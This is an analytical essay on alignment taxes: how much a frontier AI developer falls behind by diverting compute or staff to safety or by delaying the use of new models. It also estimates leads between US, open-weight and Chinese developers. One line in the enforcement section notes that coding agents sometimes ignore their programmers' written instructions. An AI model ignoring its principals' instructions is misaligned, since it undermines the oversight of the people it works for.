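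Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose models share a training recipe but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Doubling the training compute made the time horizon about 1.4 times as long.

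This support is modest. The test covers only two model families from 2024, neither of which reasons at length before answering. The Qwen time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the Llama horizons come from less careful measurements than METR's usual ones. A curve that flattens at higher compute fits the data slightly better than a straight line. Other theoretical models could also predict a straight line, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive.

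They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. The model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. Week-long tasks are delayed by about two years, and month-long tasks at 80% reliability by seven. The delay lengthens with each harder milestone, which is typical of the growth effect that slower growth in compute produces.

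The dates are now outdated. Metavert's figures put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 17.4 hours and the doubling time at 129 days. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) around mid-2027. A slowdown starting in 2028 would be too late to delay that milestone but would still delay later ones. METR's horizons are unreliable at this length, so the 2027 date is also uncertain.

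### How far a taxed developer's methods fall behind

A tax that takes a constant share of research compute does not change how fast that compute grows. In this model it therefore causes a level effect, but one that takes time to develop. Suppose a developer permanently gives up half its training compute and half its experimental compute, while compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold:

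1. On the first day, its methods are as good as its rival's and only its compute is lower. Effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, so the lag is 3.1 months.
2. The developer now finds improvements more slowly, and its methods slip behind. Since algorithms eventually grow in proportion to E^0.68, its methods settle at 0.5^0.68, or 62%, of its rival's.
3. Its effective compute settles at 0.5 × 0.62, or 31%, of its rival's. The industry takes 5.2 months to grow by that factor, so the lag ends at 5.2 months and stays there.

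For any value of λ/β, the final lag is the same as the lag for compute alone at G = 5, because faster algorithmic progress raises the developer's loss and the industry's growth in the same proportion. The G = 15 and G = 5 columns in the earlier tables therefore give the starting and final lags. For a 10% tax, the lag rises from 14 days to 24.

How fast the lag grows depends on λ. The lag here is the time since the rival had the same effective compute. With a 50% tax and a λ of 1, it is about 4 months after half a year, 4.6 months after one year and 5 months after two. With a λ of 0.5, it is 4.1 months after one year and 4.7 after two. A tax that lasts only a few months causes little more than the starting lag.

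Researchers' time matters too. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff to the second equation, giving staff about two thirds of the weight and experimental compute one third. They estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With these weights, a developer that gives up half its compute but keeps all its researchers ends up 4.4 months behind. If it also moves half its researchers to safety, it ends up 7.1 months behind, because staff grows slowly and replacing half of it takes a year and a half.

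The table shows the same calculation for taxes on different parts of research. Each percentage is the share of that part the developer gives up.

| What the developer gives up | 10%: lag at first | 10%: final lag | 50%: lag at first | 50%: final lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 14 days | 14 days | 3.1 months | 3.1 months |
| Experimental compute only | none | 10 days | none | 2.1 months |
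| All research compute, if only compute matters | 14 days | 24 days | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
| All research compute, if staff also matter | 14 days | 20 days | 3.1 months | 4.4 months |
| All research compute and the same share of staff | 14 days | 33 days | 3.1 months | 7.1 months |

A developer that looks only at its next model will underestimate the effect of a tax on experiments. Anthropic's move of more than 100 technical staff to safety work belongs in the last row if they stay in that work, though it is unknown what share of its researchers they make up.

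Adopting outside improvements keeps a developer's lag near its starting value. If a developer could adopt every new method as soon as its rival did, its methods would never fall behind, and the lag from a 50% tax on research compute would stay at 3.1 months. If half of its algorithmic gains came from outside, the final lag would be about 4.1 months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the US and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It calls following closely *drafting*, after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Followers can distill a leader's models, copy efficiency gains that the leader has already proven, or read blog posts about promising techniques.

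A leader has less to copy than a follower does, and some of its methods stay secret, at least for a time. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that its rivals did not already have it. A taxed leader should therefore expect its lag to end nearer the final values in the table.

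### When AI does the research

The Whitfill model leaves out AI systems that do research themselves. It assumes that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. If AI does much of the research, a developer that falls behind also has weaker AI to do that research, which could slow it further.

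In the extreme case, hardware is fixed and progress depends only on how good the developer's own AI already is. A developer that pauses for six weeks then follows the same path as its rival, and the lag stays at six weeks. In the Whitfill model, by contrast, the effect of a single pause fades because the missed research becomes a smaller and smaller share of all the research the developer has done.

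Although the lag stays at six weeks, the difference in capability grows if progress is accelerating. A tax that makes the developer improve 10% more slowly at every level of capability is worse, because the lag grows too. After 12 months the developer has reached what its rival reached in 10.8, and after 24 months what its rival reached in 21.6. In the table, the rival's pace doubles every year, and the capability gap is measured in months of progress at the first day's pace.

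| Time since the start | Six-week delay: lag | Six-week delay: capability gap | 10% slower: lag | 10% slower: capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 months | 2.7 months | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 years | 1.4 months | 5.3 months | 2.4 months | 9.0 months |
| 3 years | 1.4 months | 10.6 months | 3.6 months | 26.0 months |

After a year, the two developers are about equally far behind. After three years, the one that is 10% slower has a lag more than twice as long as the other's and a capability gap about two and a half times as large.

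Few taxes have this effect for long while compute keeps growing. If compute grows fivefold a year (G = 5), a developer that gives up 10% of its compute has as much as its rival had 24 days earlier. When the tax started, it also had better methods and better AI than its rival had 24 days before. As long as it keeps its staff and compute keeps growing at that rate, it therefore cannot fall more than 24 days behind. Feedback from AI can change how quickly the lag approaches that limit, but it does not change the limit.

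The lag no longer has a limit when hardware stops growing. If cutting compute tenfold made AI-driven progress six times slower, a 10% tax would slow progress by about 8%, and the lag would grow by 29 days a year indefinitely. A very fast acceleration would come close to this case, because data centres take years to build and the hardware would hardly change in the meantime.

A tax can also slow research without taking a share of compute. For example, a rule might require people to approve every change an AI makes, or keep the newest model out of research. More chips would not remove the delay, so the limit does not apply to these taxes.

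The same difference affects the time available for safety work. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pausing before the critical period, when safety work matters most, may add no time to that period and might even shorten it. felipecalerof prefers caps that rise over time or taxes with an adjustable rate. In the extreme case above, an early pause postpones the critical period by the length of the pause. A tax that slows progress by 10% stretches a 12-month critical period to more than 13 months, but if only one developer is taxed, its rivals get the extra time too.

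### How strong the feedback is

The best public evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That conflicts with a simple reading of the Whitfill model, in which progress speeds up only when compute growth does. Experimental compute could have grown faster than training compute, but METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

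*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a tentative share of about 80%, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 times, which leaves almost nothing to explain, to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

These estimates roughly indicate how much progress a developer would lose by giving up AI assistance altogether. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38%. A developer that stopped using AI for research would then fall 4.5 months further behind an otherwise identical rival every year. At 1.4 times the old pace and the same 80% share, it would fall 2.7 months further behind every year. Either loss is much larger than the lag from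 any tax share Anthropic is likely to choose. On these estimates, though, most progress still comes from sources other than AI.

Earlier estimates were lower. thezvi says they rose from at least 1.5 times in the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, to about 1.7 times for a later Haiku model and 1.9 times in METR's assessment. Part of the rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the pace itself may not have risen that much in six weeks. Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

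Anthropic reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. For this conversion, the uncertainty around these figures matters far more than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

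METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

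Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Even if these ratings are accurate, a twelvefold gain at individual tasks has come with less than a twofold gain in the pace of the models' improvement. The gap suggests that researchers still wait for experiments or decisions, that the extra work is less valuable, or that people overrate their gains. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. (Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this.)

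The evidence supports a moderate feedback now but doesn't settle whether that feedback will strengthen. Most of the evidence concerns well-specified tasks, and if the gains do not carry over to choosing research directions, the present doubling is a poor basis for predicting later gains.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic's new rule targets this feedback. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, safety and security research is exempt. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the wait (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He also proposed a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days at first. The law would cover models with "significantly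 greater capabilities" than earlier ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

According to METR's report, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If each model brought a 14-day wait and research stopped completely during it, the waits would add up to about four months a year. But staff can keep working with the previous model, so the developer loses only the extra help the new model would have given.

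We can estimate that difference from how fast the pace of research is rising. Suppose the pace doubles every year because AI keeps improving. A developer that uses models 60 days old works at the pace of 60 days ago, which is 11% slower than a rival's pace today. In general, a wait of w days slows progress by 1 − 2^(−w/365). The table converts this into days of lag added each year. The second column assumes the pace rises only 1.4-fold a year, in line with METR's lower estimate.

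| Wait after each model | Lag added per year if the pace doubles yearly | Lag added per year if it rises 1.4-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 60 days | 39 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 57 days | 29 days |

These figures are slight overestimates, because a slower developer's models also improve by less during each wait. They depend on the assumptions that METR's measure of acceleration can be used as a yearly rise in pace, and that AI causes the entire rise. If other factors contribute, the developer loses less by waiting.

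Lifland reports results of the same order from the AI Futures Project's model, which represents how AI takes over research in more detail. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration, delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay is longer for the second milestone, as it would be under a growth effect. The uncertainty around all the medians is large.

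In Lifland's model, Anthropic's single six-week pretraining delay postpones full automation of research by a median of only two to three days. A two-week wait repeated after every model postpones it by about five times as much, because it removes part of the feedback from every generation.

Lifland's longer-wait estimates are generous because they assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A law limited to models with significantly greater capabilities might not cover a developer that improves its models in many small steps. Suppose Anthropic had finished Model 2 in mid-July and the law had barred the company from using it for capability research until mid-September or mid-October. If Model 3 did not count as a significant advance, staff could have used it as soon as it was finished, possibly while Model 2 was still barred. To prevent this, the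 agency would need a definition that counts small steps together.

Enforcement is harder still for the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides what counts as capability research. Tech Trenches compares the rule to the written instructions that programmers give coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore. The exemption for safety work depends on the same unclear distinction. Better tools for checking a model's answers, for example, can make it safer but also provide a training signal that makes it more capable. If staff used a new model for such work during the wait, the delay would in practice be shorter than 14 days. The exemption would also help safety research by giving safety researchers a better assistant than capability researchers for two weeks after each new model.

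How far Anthropic falls behind also depends on who else waits. By these estimates, it falls five to ten days further behind its rivals each year while it is the only company with the rule. If a law made every US developer wait 60 to 90 days, they would all slow down together and the gaps between them would stay about the same. They would lose the full 20 to 57 days a year only against developers outside the law, and less against followers who rely on US models and methods, because those followers would slow down too.

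## How large the leads between developers are

A two-week delay matters little to a developer six months ahead, but a developer ten days ahead can lose its lead. Published estimates put the leading US developers between a few weeks and a few months apart. They put the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, about four to seven months behind the frontier, and Chinese developers two months to a year behind. The estimates differ partly because the gaps are uncertain and partly because people measure different things.

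### The leading US developers

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the scores' margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen some of these leads.

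A model stays first for seven weeks, but a company can stay first for much longer. OpenAI led without a break from 16 April to 18 November 2025 by replacing o3 with o3-pro, then GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. During those seven months, OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival was about three months at most, because xAI's Grok 4 matched o3's score after 84 days and Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5's score after 103 days.

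A lag should be compared with the leader's distance to second place. The table gives that distance for mid-June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with a score of 161.3. The last two columns convert distance into time. One divides the number of points a developer is behind the leader by 14, the number of points Epoch AI finds the frontier gains each year. The other counts the time since any model first reached the developer's score.

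| Developer | Model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind, from points | Months behind, from dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 |

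Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart fits OpenAI and Anthropic well but fits Google and Meta only loosely, because both were closer to Alibaba than to OpenAI on that date.

These distances can change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, Anthropic's best released model was five points behind, or 4.3 months. Forty-seven days later the gap was a third of a point. It closed that fast because Anthropic had been holding back its Mythos model since February, not because it made four months of progress in those weeks. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had been several months ahead for part of that time, so an outsider comparing released models in April would have named the wrong leader.

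By September the order had changed again, and it varied by subject. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, a gap of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering benchmarks. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. They describe the result as a tie with Fable 5.1, which had scored 164 a month earlier. Epoch refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models, which can shift old scores, and here the shift was two points, as large as Astra's September lead, so scores are only safe to compare if they come from the same edition.

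In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), eight points above Astra's September score. If scores rise 14 points a year, OpenAI would be almost seven months behind. At the 27 points a year that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies, it would be about three and a half months behind. The true gap is probably smaller, because refits may account for some of the eight points and OpenAI has a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout it halted in September.

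### Open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag the best models of any kind by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many random resamples of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

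The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is 6.9 months, with an interval of 6 to 9.4 months. The same scores therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months. Six or seven is the better figure to compare with an alignment tax, because the lag formula gives the time to reach a rival's level, and after four months the open model has only reached a level that might match its rival's.

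Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low for two other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared the two kinds of benchmark and found that the gap was almost twice as large on private ones. That would turn four months into nearly eight. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, since people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model scores lower.

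In September, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. Its trends have the horizons of open models doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5, which would close the gap in less than a year. But if the frontier doubles every 129 days (4.2 months), as Metavert estimates, the gap would take about four years to close. I would not rely on either date, since a small change in a fitted trend moves it by years.

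#### Cyber capabilities

The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models also matters because it is the time defenders have to prepare before a capability is available without safeguards. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed ones in AISI's tests of specific hacking tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months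 using time horizons for hacking tasks.

These estimates are fairly close to each other, but a model can lead on one benchmark and trail on another. GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

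The measured lead also depends heavily on the token budget that testers give each model. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus estimates that horizons double every 5.7 months, so this increase equals about ten months of progress. That is more than the gap between open and closed models, so giving the two sides different budgets could erase the measured gap or double it.

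Developers' own claims are even less reliable. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 performs comparably to the best US models. But a joint assessment by the US and British governments found it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 but didn't estimate the gap in months. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

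### China

Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei puts the gap at six to twelve months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses six to seven months in its December 2026 analysis, guided by Epoch's average.

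The Chinese and open-weight models in these comparisons overlap but are not the same group. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.7-Max without releasing its weights. Epoch's average for China also covers a longer period, going back to 2023, while its four-month figure for open models covers only early 2026.

ChinaTalk argues that Epoch's seven-month estimate understates the US lead because Epoch dates each model by its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, bringing the lead to nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, and Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos suggests the right figure varies by model.

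The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the lowest recent estimate of the gap, two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. It also notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in April 2026. Usage is weak evidence of capability, because cheap models attract users who don't need the best one. The June scores in the table point to a gap of about seven months.

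### Drafting

Distillation gets the most attention of the ways that followers use a leader's work to keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million, mostly about coding. In September, Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

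Other channels need no access to the leader's models at all:

- US laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for the simulated environments they use in reinforcement learning. Months later, the sellers offer the same goods more widely and for much less. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes the resulting delay as a predictable lag in access, which says little about the quality of a laboratory's research.
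- A follower can adopt efficiency gains that a leader has already proven, and skip the experiments that failed.
- Researchers read each other's posts and talk at parties, and spies can steal secrets or weights.
- Chips can also leak. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned US chips in Thailand, as well as on data it obtained illicitly from US laboratories.

US companies are trying to close the first channel. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data, though it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. A grey market in China already resells access to Claude through overseas proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning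 also does little to protect coding ability, because customers who use Claude to write software have to see its edits and commands. A follower can train on these and run tests to check the code.

#### How much drafting is worth

ChinaTalk's estimate of a 13- to 14-month lead without drafting builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. IFP starts from the compute available to the leading US laboratories, about 16 times what Chinese ones have, and infers from past scaling that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that the other channels shorten it a little more.

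A 16-fold shortage of compute is a tax share of 94%, so the lag formula can be used to check IFP's figure of 13 months. The formula gives a similar 12.3 months at G = 15, but 21 months at G = 5 and 8.5 at G = 50. With an observed gap of seven months, drafting could be worth between 1.5 and 14 months. The growth rate changes the lag by far more months here than it does for a 10% tax, because the shortage is so large.

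IFP's two estimates, a 13-month gap from compute alone and a 6.5-month reduction from drafting, imply a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch observed. This is some support for the method, but ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and the fit gets worse after its own correction for internal models. If the true gap is nine months and compute alone would produce 13, drafting closes only four of those months.

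The calculation also attributes everything that compute doesn't explain to drafting, but the same gap could appear without any copying if Chinese laboratories used their chips better. ChinaTalk considers this unlikely and cites Anson Ho's argument that laboratories with little compute have no reason to find better methods faster than those with a lot. Ho's article, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), notes that less compute makes experiments harder to run. *America First*, a commentary that also argues that Chinese progress depends on US models, concedes that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It adds that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that US ones now rely on, and questions whether anyone could separate the contributions.

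Drafting behind US developers seems to gain Chinese developers about four to seven months, though the true figure could be well outside that range. Even four months would mean that a substantial part of China's position depends on what US developers release.

#### Why a lead is not a fixed quantity

Followers learn from the leader, so the leader's choices change the size of its lead, and holding back a release affects that lead differently from slowing research.

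Suppose Chinese developers can stay seven months behind the newest US release by copying, and their own research keeps them from falling more than 13 months behind the best US internal model. US developers now hold models for two months before release, so their true lead is nine months. If they held each model for six months longer, copying alone would leave Chinese developers 15 months behind the best internal model, but their own research would limit the gap to 13. The true US lead would therefore grow from nine months to 13, while the lead in products that customers can buy would shrink from seven months to five.

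This is a simplified version of an argument that ChinaTalk makes in rounder numbers. If drafting is worth about six months and US laboratories hold their models back for an extra six, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. The argument is strongest for distillation, because a longer hold doesn't prevent chip smuggling or the theft of weights, and it delays what followers learn from published results only if the developer holds those back too. Even for distillation, the hold may not work if the developer gives selected customers early access, because distillers may get access as well.

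If the leader slows its research instead, its lead shrinks. A six-week halt shortens the lead by up to six weeks, because followers can keep progressing as before by learning from several months' worth of released models. They benefit less as they get closer, since there is less left to copy, and a follower that only copied could never pass the leader. But Chinese laboratories also do their own research, so a long enough slowdown would put them ahead. How soon depends on how fast they progress without a leader to follow, which nobody has observed because US models have been ahead for as long as Epoch has kept scores.

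## What size of tax careful developers could absorb

A developer can pay an alignment tax and stay in front as long as the lag from the tax is shorter than its lead. For a tax on compute, the formula that turned a pause into an equivalent tax share also gives this limit. If L is the lead in months:

**Largest tax share = 1 − G^(−L/12)**

Stated as an overhead, the same limit is G^(L/12) − 1.

| Lead | Share at G = 5 | Share at G = 15 | Overhead at G = 5 | Overhead at G = 15 |
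|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 19% | 30% | 24% | 44% |
| Three months | 33% | 49% | 50% | 97% |
| Six months | 55% | 74% | 124% | 287% |
| Twelve months | 80% | 93% | 400% | 1,400% |

The median model stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for seven weeks, and OpenAI's largest lead over its nearest rival in 2025 was about three months. A seven-week lead would easily cover the delay from a 10% tax on research compute, and a three-month lead would just about cover a tax of a third. That is close to a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, which Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

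The G = 5 column is the safer guide for a permanent tax, because the lag eventually reaches the value for compute alone. The G = 15 column fits a tax that lasts a few months.

These shares are upper limits. A developer that gives up the full share ends up level with its rival, and few developers know their lead to within a month. At G = 5, a developer that believes it is three months ahead but is really two months ahead would fall a month behind by giving up 33%. Keeping one month in reserve lowers the limit for a three-month lead to 24% at G = 5 and 36% at G = 15.

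### A budget for a three-month lead

Lags from different kinds of tax also add up. Suppose a developer gives up some research compute, so the models it trains match those an untaxed rival trained *a* days earlier. Its safety training then lowers capability by a few points, which the frontier takes *b* days to gain. Finally, it tests each finished model for *c* days before release. On any date, its customers have models as capable as those the rival's customers had *a* + *b* + *c* days earlier.

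| Tax | Size | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute moved to safety | 10%, at G = 5 | 24 days |
| Capability lost in safety training | 1 ECI point, at 14 points a year | 26 days |
| Testing before release | Two weeks | 14 days |
| Total | | 64 days |

A three-month lead is 91 days, so this developer would still be 27 days ahead. Doubling the compute share to 20% would bring the total delay to 91 days and use up the lead. With a seven-week lead, the developer would end up 15 days behind even on the original budget.

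The sum is approximate, because the frontier moves in jumps and some taxes overlap. If the developer runs its tests while still finishing the model, they add less than the full two weeks. The tests delay only the product, so research lags by 50 days.

Developers could also take the extra safety compute from customers instead of research. Gan models a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on their original dates and the developer keeps its full lead. If it comes from research, capabilities arrive later, but research slows by a smaller percentage than its compute is cut, because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Halving research compute, for example, slows research to 71% of its original speed.

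In Gan's baseline, customers give up 11.5% of their service during an 18-month period of rapid progress, or about two months' worth. Spending that compute on safety, with more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. Allowing cuts to research as well lowers these probabilities by less than one more percentage point. The probabilities come from a scenario built on other people's risk judgments, so they are useful for comparing policies but not as forecasts.

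In Gan's model, compute grows on a fixed schedule regardless of what customers pay. A real developer that served its customers less would earn less and might buy fewer chips, so some of the lag would return later. Taking compute from research is also better when research already uses a large share of it, above about 64% in the baseline. Gan notes that at least 73% of one frontier laboratory's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts for 2026.

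Gan caps the delay to any capability at 12 months, to represent a rival that could overtake the careful developer. That is far longer than any measured lead between US laboratories, and about the longest lead over China that Amodei attributes to them.

### When every leading developer pays

If every leading developer gives up 10% of its research compute, each falls 24 days behind where it would have been, and the gaps between them stay the same. The most they can give up then depends on their lead over the nearest developer that doesn't do the same, instead of their leads over each other. If that developer is a Chinese laboratory nine months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, the limit for US developers rises to 70% of research compute at G = 5 and 87% at G = 15.

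The same rules can impose a heavier tax on a small developer than on a large one, because a secure computing system or a team of evaluators costs roughly the same for both. A $1 billion safety programme would take 4% of a $25 billion research budget and 20% of a $5 billion one. At G = 5, the larger developer would lose nine days and the smaller one 51. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticised Amodei's proposals on related grounds, arguing that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies shut others out.

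Developers have had trouble agreeing voluntarily on a common tax. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down that applied only if every rival did the same.

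Conditions like these are reasonable for each company, but they mean companies would absorb the least tax when the race is closest. Anthropic's behaviour in November fits its new policy. Its six-week delay was between a fifth and two fifths of its nominal lead over OpenAI at the time, although the true lead was probably shorter.

### What developers would choose to pay

Whether a developer can afford a tax is a different question from whether it will choose to pay one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the choice with a model of a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

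**Performance = B × (performance compute)^β**

**Safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)**

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Safety here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, which would hurt everyone. Jensen and colleagues computed what each developer does when it responds as well as it can to the others.

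When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A higher price leads everyone to buy less compute for both safety and performance, and the result depends on which reduction has the larger effect on the odds of avoiding a disaster. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, halving all compute raises a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 41%. If θ is 0.5, the same cut lowers them by 16%.

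Giving one developer a large enough advantage makes the outcome as safe as one likes, because its competitors can't keep up and it can win while still spending heavily on safety. A small advantage can make the outcome less safe. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, explains that developers slightly behind may catch up by trading safety for performance. Making compute cheaper for a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe, because the rivals take more risks.

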